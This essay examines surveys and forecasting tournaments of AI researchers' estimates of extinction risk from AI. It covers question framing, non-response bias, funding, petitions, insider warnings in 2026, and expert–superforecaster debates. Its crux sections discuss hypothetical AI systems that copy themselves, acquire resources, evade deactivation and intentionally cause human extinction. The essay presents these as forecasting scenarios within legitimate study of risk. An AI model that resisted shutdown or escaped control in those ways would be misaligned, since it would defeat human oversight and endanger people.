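All of these questions specify what people should think about. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London instead gave researchers a blank box and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

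The team sees the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. It thinks researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie in how people use it, and that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, is a little more careful in the summary for Responsible AI UK, where she says the 3% gives an incomplete picture because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values.

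Some of the other 97% may also see a serious risk of extinction, because respondents did not write down every harm that concerned them. The same survey also gave them a list of possible harms and let them tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 77% ticked misinformation, almost nine times the share who wrote it in the box. Similarly, 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, while 4% wrote about privacy.

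The box recorded only each person's biggest worry, so every researcher could give extinction a 5% chance without any of them mentioning it. Someone who gives it a 1% chance may still worry about it most, because so much would be lost.

Similar questions got similar results in the two surveys. ESPAI respondents rated how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked lower, though more than 30% of respondents thought even the lowest-ranked scenario deserved at least substantial concern. So the researchers whose 5% median made headlines also ranked everyday harms above losing control of AI.

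The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. "Existential risk" was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together, these five categories add up to 12%, which would put them ahead of malicious use. That is an upper limit, because some answers may appear in several categories and many probably had nothing to do with extinction. But the team combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into one cluster, which covered nearly a quarter of the answers. Combining the worries about advanced AI in the same way would have made them look much less marginal.

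One clear advantage of a blank box over a list is that respondents can't choose a risk they had never heard of. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a similar question for the public: the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. Asking researchers such a question is a good way to find out what they will talk about with colleagues or want to work on.

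### Does asking about extinction plant the idea?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. He also objected to having to assume that HLMI will one day exist, and thought that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would wipe people out.

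Parts of this criticism are easy to answer. Of the questions about extinction or extremely bad outcomes, only the five-way question assumes HLMI, and the others produced medians at least as high. Some possible results would also not have helped the alarmists, since respondents were free to write 0%, and a median of zero would have been very reassuring. Grace points out that about half of the respondents had to consider harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. The extinction questions came near the end.

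The objection that the question plants the idea is harder to dismiss. A researcher who has never thought about extinction learns from the question that somebody considers it worth asking about, and 0% may then seem rash. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Many of them were probably reporting an impression they had formed in a few seconds. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers. He would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

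O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. The first point is a fair warning to readers. The second is less convincing, because a set of 1,321 probabilities shows both how far apart people are and how many of them are near 0% or 100%. A one-line answer about someone's biggest worry shows neither, since a researcher who writes "misinformation" may be certain that it will ruin democracy or only mildly bothered by it.

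Grace defends the question by arguing that people need to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. That seems right. Nobody can learn how likely researchers think extinction is without mentioning it. If the question is leading, the best remedy is to vary it and compare the answers.

### A question about dates, a headline about danger

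A 2016 dispute shows what goes wrong when a poll doesn't ask about the question it is meant to settle. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was annoyed by the attention given to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to the surveys of researchers that Bostrom cited. He had AAAI send a single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers honored for long and significant contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the wording. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

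Of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the poll had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was among the best-known researchers warning about the risk, but he was also one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as evidence that experts weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same data could have supported the headline that 75% of experts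 think superintelligence is inevitable. They also pointed out that nobody ignores the catastrophic risks of climate change just because they are decades away.

They were right about the inference. Etzioni's best defense would have been that a distant danger is less urgent, and his poll did show that few fellows expected superintelligence soon. But the answer options were too coarse to show this well. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500, and a fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have chosen that answer because it seemed more likely.

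The evidence on the other side was also thin. Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 15% or more. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could have meant as few as 15 people, and a result that is "on balance bad" need not be a catastrophe. But Bostrom did ask about good and bad outcomes. In his published response, Etzioni said that his article had offered unique data, but he did not address the objection that his question was about dates.

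### What careful design can fix

Survey designers can fix some problems if they find them early enough. The ESPAI team tested new questions by having AI researchers and students take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. This catches ambiguous wording, but not all confusion. In 2023, about 200 of the roughly 2,750 people who answered questions about dates gave lower probabilities for longer periods, such as a lower chance of HLMI within 20 years than within 10. That is impossible, so the team had to discard those answers.

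Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question lets researchers measure how large a framing effect is, and publishing every version prevents anyone from picking only the most striking one. Keeping the questions the same from year to year protects comparisons over time, even though it also preserves old mistakes. For example, the third period in the HLMI question is 40 years, while the other questions use 50, because the team has kept an error from an early survey.

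But randomization can't show which version is right. Averaging the answers from two formats gives a figure between them, and adding a third format would change that figure. Designers can also test only the variations they think of. The XPT team had thought hard about framing effects but, by its employee's account, had not spent much time on the difference between percentages and odds. The answers to ESPAI's four questions about extinction-like outcomes agree in many respects, but all four questions ask for percentages, so this agreement doesn't show how the same researchers would have answered if asked for "1 in X".

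## Do the people who answer speak for the field?

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading result if the people who answer it hold different views from those who don't. This error is called non-response bias, and ESPAI is exposed to it because most of the researchers the team wrote to never replied. In 2023 the team collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 people answered from the remaining 18,459 addresses, a response rate of 15%.

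### What the missing 85% could do to the result

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Only 15% of the people the survey reached answered it, so these "worried" researchers make up about 6% of everyone reached. The true share of worried researchers could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 85% who didn't answer are worried, to 91%, if all of them are. The survey can't narrow that range without some assumption about the people who didn't answer.

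Nobody believes either extreme. A true share of 6% would mean that every worried researcher replied, compared with about a tenth of the others. It is more useful to suppose that worried researchers were *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else. The true share is then

$$\frac{0.38}{0.38+0.62\,r}$$

| *r* | Worried researchers who answered | Others who answered | True share who are worried |
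|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 12% | 18% | 48% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| 3 | 34% | 11% | 17% |

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, about one AI author in six would still be worried. For the true share to be as low as 10%, *r* would have to be about 5.5.

The median of 5% is less certain than the claim that a substantial minority of researchers is worried. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were more than 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as the rest, they would be a minority of the field, and the true median would be below 5%.

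A long exchange under AI Impacts' announcement of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum was about how large *r* might be. One commenter argued that a survey with a 15% response rate on such a loaded subject should hardly change anyone's mind, and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for rates above 60%. Such rules make sense because, at a 60% response rate, the same 38% would put the true share between 23% and 63% without any assumptions.

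Another commenter replied that an *r* of 2 or 3 was implausibly large, since people had only agreed to answer questions about progress in AI. This commenter thought 1.5 was more likely, in either direction, so a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. The commenter added that bias is less of a problem for comparisons between questions or between years, which seems right as long as the same kinds of people answer each time.

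The ESPAI team defends its 15% response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But this only shows that other surveys have the same problem.

### How different were the people who answered?

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could still follow links to earlier ESPAI surveys or look up the organizers, some of whom are well known in AI safety. To see whether such associations mattered, Katja Grace tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including those of two institutes known for their work on AI risk. AI Impacts reports that every combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the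 same time.

Paying respondents gave them a reason to answer that was unrelated to their opinions. The team first offered $50 to 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour. A larger payment might not raise the response rate much further. Grace told the forum commenters that she had tried $100 and that, if anything, fewer people replied, though the skeptical commenter found this hard to believe.

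Few people left once they saw the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened the 2023 survey, 492 answered nothing, and 95% of the rest reached the end. The 492 could look at up to three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them left because they thought the risk was nonsense, counting them as unworried would lower the share of worried researchers from 38% to about 32%.

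This defense is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. About 180 of the 738 participants that year didn't answer the five-way question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If none of them was worried, the share who were worried in 2022 would be about 36% instead of 48%. Dropouts could in principle explain all of the apparent fall in worry between 2022 and 2023, although many may simply have run out of time.

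The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Some groups were clearly underrepresented.

| Group | How often they took part | Their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
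| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for North America and Europe |

Correcting for these differences would change the results little. Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, and more respondents from Asia would raise the estimates of risk. The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary characteristic affects participation. The largest difference, between industry and academia, corresponds to an *r* of about 1.6. The true share of worried researchers would be about 28% if being worried made people more likely to answer by the same factor, and about 50% if it made them less likely to answer by that factor.

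Seniority mattered slightly more when the team measured it by years instead of citations. Among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The comparison did not test whether these people were also less likely to reply. If they were, the survey would somewhat overstate how worried the field is.

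### Would it matter if safety enthusiasts flocked to the survey?

Grace thinks that people who work on existential risk from AI were probably more likely to take part. A handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an option that the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine." Even if all of them were worried, about 31% of the remaining respondents were too.

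The best evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median is that people who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to have answered to warn people about them. On the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, but, as with the safety leaders, they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

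The paper's appendix also reports a much starker difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. This is hard to trust because the next table puts the median for that outcome at 5% in both groups. If 71% of one group had answered more than 10%, that group's median would be above 10%.

### What the checks can't rule out

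The team compared respondents with non-respondents only on facts it could look up, such as sex or citations, so the comparisons can't show whether the two groups differ in their views on extinction. A sample could match the field perfectly on those characteristics and still contain too many worried researchers.

The vague invitation didn't mention risk, but it may also have attracted people for a reason related to risk. A researcher who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to spend 16 minutes answering questions about its future than one who thinks such talk is silly, and may also be more likely to believe that things could go very badly. This could be true even of people who had hardly thought about the subject before, so their median of 5% doesn't rule out this bias. But people who expect great things from AI may be especially optimistic about it, which could bias the results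 the other way.

Some people decline to take part because of their views. Thomas Dietterich did so after reading the questions. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents to explain why they hadn't answered. Only 12 did, and two of them gave objections such as that the survey is used to argue for slowing AI down or draws attention away from "systemic problems". A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have objections like these. If all of those people are unworried and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of worried researchers falls from 38% to about 35%. So these objectors would change the result little unless there are far more of them than the poll suggested.

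Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email to ask her for more work. She suspects that, because of this habit, surveys overrepresent junior people and people who are eager to be heard. Mitchell also objects that the team left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. That problem is separate from non-response, because even a 100% response rate would not have brought in people who publish only at ethics conferences. People who publish on AI ethics might well give more weight to discrimination or surveillance than to extinction.

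Inviting fewer people and making more effort to get each of them to respond could reduce the remaining uncertainty. The skeptical commenter suggested drawing a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent more. If the response rate reached 60% and the answers stayed the same, the case for a large bias would be very weak. Grace agrees that her team could do more of this, for example by paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

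The University College London survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry, had a response rate of about 4%, according to AI Impacts. Grace adds that its team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, did not explain clearly how it chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, so her judgment isn't neutral. But with a response rate that low, the 3% who mentioned existential risk is not a precise estimate for the field. The survey had more than 4,000 respondents, so the team must have invited roughly 100,000 people. That list was much longer than ESPAI's and probably covered parts of the field that ESPAI missed.

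### Who pays for the questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for ESPAI. Scientific American reports that Effective Altruism Funds also contributed money. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Critics suspect that funders with this view influenced how the survey asks about extinction.

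Grace answers that her team has little reason to please funders, since money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of that money goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She finds it implausible that a team would spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it for its funders. She also points out that she has written at length about the weaknesses of the argument that AI will cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think.

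This is a good answer to the charge of rigging the results. The team also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymized data, so critics can check for manipulation. But funders can influence a field without dishonesty, by paying for some surveys and not others. A survey about extinction may be easy to fund because wealthy donors care about extinction. An equally careful survey about AI and labor rights might have produced different headlines, even if researchers held the same views. The funding therefore seems a better reason to ask which surveys haven't been done than to distrust the numbers in this one.

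### Signatures without a total

Surveys at least record the people who disagree. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 1,000 respondents were worried in the sense used above, and a petition would have left out the roughly 1,700 who were not.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known petition about AI risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. Before that, privately worried researchers might have kept quiet for fear of being the only one. The organizers checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names were at least genuine.

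*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, lists eminent signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that no executives from Meta had signed. Once these people had signed, it was no longer reasonable to say that only people who don't understand AI worry about extinction.

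But the sentence contains no probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could sign it, because a 0.5% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 40 million, while someone who puts it at 20% could refuse because they dislike the comparison with nuclear war or don't want to sign anything alongside the head of OpenAI. The organizers also did not report how many people declined or never heard of the statement, so we can't tell from the number of signatures what share of the field supports it.

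The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement warns of a "real risk" that automated AI research will make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them, and it asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately.

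The statement doesn't say how many people the companies employ, so the share who signed is unknown. The 1,171 signatures would be a majority of 2,000 employees but only about 2% of 50,000. It also isn't obvious whether the total should include only researchers or also salespeople and lawyers. The request is modest, too, since an employee can want the option of slowing down without thinking that anyone should use it now, or that extinction is likely. Seeing senior executives on the list probably made signing easier for their staff, and may have put some under a pressure to sign that anonymous survey respondents don't face.

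### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two colleagues backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

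Others soon joined in. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher who had led safety work at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such warnings.

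These are first-hand reports of what particular people believe, and there is no good reason to doubt them on that point. But Coxon and Marks were also describing what AI developers in general believe, and their accounts are much weaker evidence of that than a survey. People, especially those who work on safety, hear most from colleagues who share their concerns. The replies to a viral post are skewed further, because people who agree with it are the most likely to reply.

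Marks's remark about seniority could be true of frontier companies even though ESPAI found no such pattern among published authors. Seniority in a company is different from years in a field, and a company's leaders may know things that others don't. Bengio argues, according to a Chinese news report (董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*), that scientists at the leading companies can notice risks months before a model reaches the public. If that is right, a few well-placed people may be worth listening to even if they are unrepresentative. But outsiders can't check what these people have seen. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore the insiders, though they also call their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

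### Reasons to exaggerate, reasons to play it down

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say that talk of catastrophe makes the companies' products sound powerful, which raises their valuations and invites regulation that only the largest firms can afford to comply with. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, which did nothing to reduce this suspicion.

This explanation doesn't fit Coxon very well. He had left after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports his point that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also says he gave up his equity to leave. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Attention is also a reward, and his post had passed 150 million views by September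 10.

People in the field also have reasons to play the risk down. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press and express much more fear in private. That is plausible, since a chief executive would find it hard to tell investors that the product may kill them. But nobody outside those private conversations can confirm the claim. It is also hard to test, because both alarming and reassuring public statements could count as evidence of fear.

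People who dismiss the risk also have financial or institutional interests. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun considers Anthropic's chief executive "deluded", and also covers LeCun's plans for his own new AI company. A Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", and the Pentagon wants to use AI. Discounting the opinion of everyone with such an interest would leave hardly anyone to ask who understands frontier AI.

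An anonymous survey removes most of these incentives, because an answer nobody can trace won't affect a share price or win an argument on X. In the 2023 ESPAI, industry and academic researchers gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment, so there was no sign that people in industry were privately much more or less frightened than academics. But "industry" included far more than the frontier companies, and the survey took place almost three years before Coxon resigned. An anonymous poll of all researchers at those companies would test Marks's claim directly, if most of them answered.

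## Why do experts disagree, and does discussion bring them together?

Unrepresentative samples and ambiguous questions can't explain all of the variation in estimates of AI risk. Even people who spend months on a carefully defined question give very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion brings the two sides closer together, and both times it changed very little.

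### Four months of argument

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Eighty were superforecasters, and the other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

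The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team could read another team's summary of its forecasts and reasons before revising its own forecasts. Participants could earn prizes for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good forecasts that both groups could accept.

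*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in a forecasting tournament did not materially change the views of either AI experts or superforecasters. The median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 stayed at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For the tournament's broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other causes of extinction, but the difference was most pronounced for AI.

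The two groups came to very different conclusions about the century, but their expectations for the next decade or so were often fairly similar. For example, the experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

Readers of the results offered several explanations. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before the tournament, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. One participant thought that engagement had faded as the tournament went on, and another had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time among people who shared their views. If any of this was the main problem, a longer debate among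 better-prepared people should have brought them closer to agreement.

### A longer debate among fewer people

The institute ran that debate in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved the concerned group.

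The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for about 35 moderated video calls.

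The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's arguments largely matched what the other group had written. Both groups knew, for instance, that the skeptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can summarize an argument well without really appreciating how strong it is, and a few participants did complain that the other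 group had misunderstood them. But if 80 hours is too little to understand the dispute, hardly any official or voter will ever understand it.

The groups also disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

### Looking for a crux

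A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. If two people disagree about the risk of a catastrophe only because they disagree about how soon AI will be able to improve itself, they can wait and see. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all of those will have an answer by 2030.

For each candidate event *C*, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of a catastrophe *U* if it did. The team then worked out what they should believe if it didn't happen, using the rule

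$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(U\mid \text{not }C)$$

Suppose Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. This question would be among the better cruxes for the concerned group, but by the team's measure its answer would give Alice only about 2% of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

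The crux that best brought the two groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The team illustrated the question's effect with two participants, whom it called Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe, now | If "yes" | If "no" |
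|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" on the best crux would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The team combined their forecasts into a 22% chance of "yes", which gives an expected gap of about 21.6 points. Resolving the crux would therefore reduce the disagreement by about one point, or 5%, on average.

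Even that 5% depends on whose forecast one uses. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% chance of "yes", because anyone who expects new evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it already. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the forecast of Blake, who thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does.

Resolving the crux also wouldn't bring the groups' estimates close together. If METR doesn't find these abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. If it does, the median skeptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

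The typical member of either group would not change their estimate at all if any of three often-debated events happened: the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, AI systems wrote hit apps and published review articles by themselves, or the government required testing before release.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics would respond more if the typical superforecaster came to estimate the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Participants probably assumed that people whose judgment they trust would have a good reason for changing their minds, but didn't assume the same about the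 other side.

These conditional forecasts are shaky. One question concerned two separate events by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After thinking for about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, which implied that such disasters would make them *less* worried. The concerned participants also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but several later lowered them because of new attention from policymakers. The team never asked how forecasts would change if several surprises came together, which might move people much more than any single crux.

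### A quarrel partly about dates

Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful. The median chance they gave that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the skeptics thought that the remaining tasks, the slow progress of robotics and the time it takes to deploy new technology would keep humans in charge for much longer than the concerned group expected. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

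The groups nearly agree about the risk over a long enough period. The team asked about bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period.

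This is a surprising amount of agreement, but forecasts for the year 3000 are even less reliable than forecasts for 2100, and a long list of bad outcomes makes agreement easier. Besides timing, the groups disagreed enormously about what goals powerful AI would have. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. The concerned thought that most goals would give a capable system some reason to take humans' resources or remove humans as a threat. The skeptics thought such goals were possible but were a small share of those an AI might have.

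### Where the burden of proof lies

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

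One participant said that skeptics assume success by default and concerned participants assume failure. A skeptic lists what would have to go wrong: someone has to build a superintelligent AI, it has to have dangerous goals, people have to fail to stop it, and so on. With five such steps and a 30% chance of each, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A concerned participant lists what would have to go right. With five safeguards that each have an 80% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a risk of about 67%.

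Each calculation is only as good as its list of conditions. The skeptic's method goes wrong if one failure makes the next more likely, or if there are many separate routes to disaster. The concerned participant's method goes wrong if a single safeguard would be enough, or if people can repair a safeguard after it fails. The result depends largely on which outcome each person assumes needs a long list of conditions.

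The groups also drew on different historical examples. The skeptics thought of technologies that spread slowly and scares that came to little, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, while the concerned thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, but the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems first. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know what causes these differences, but they mention training, personality, social incentives and motivated reasoning as possibilities.

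The debate does show that the skeptics weren't complacent. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### What conditional questions locate

Asking the same people about different scenarios can separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. LEAP did this in its ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

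Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and that two forecasters both accept these figures. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and arrives at an overall risk of 2.8%. The other gives it a 60% chance and arrives at 6.8%. They disagree only about speed, and by 2030 they will know who was right. No opinion about speed could take either of them below 2% or above 10%, so a forecaster who says 0.1% or 25% must have a different view of how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

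The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because laws and institutions have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. They disagreed less about whether smaller disasters would happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on this question, with a median of 70%.

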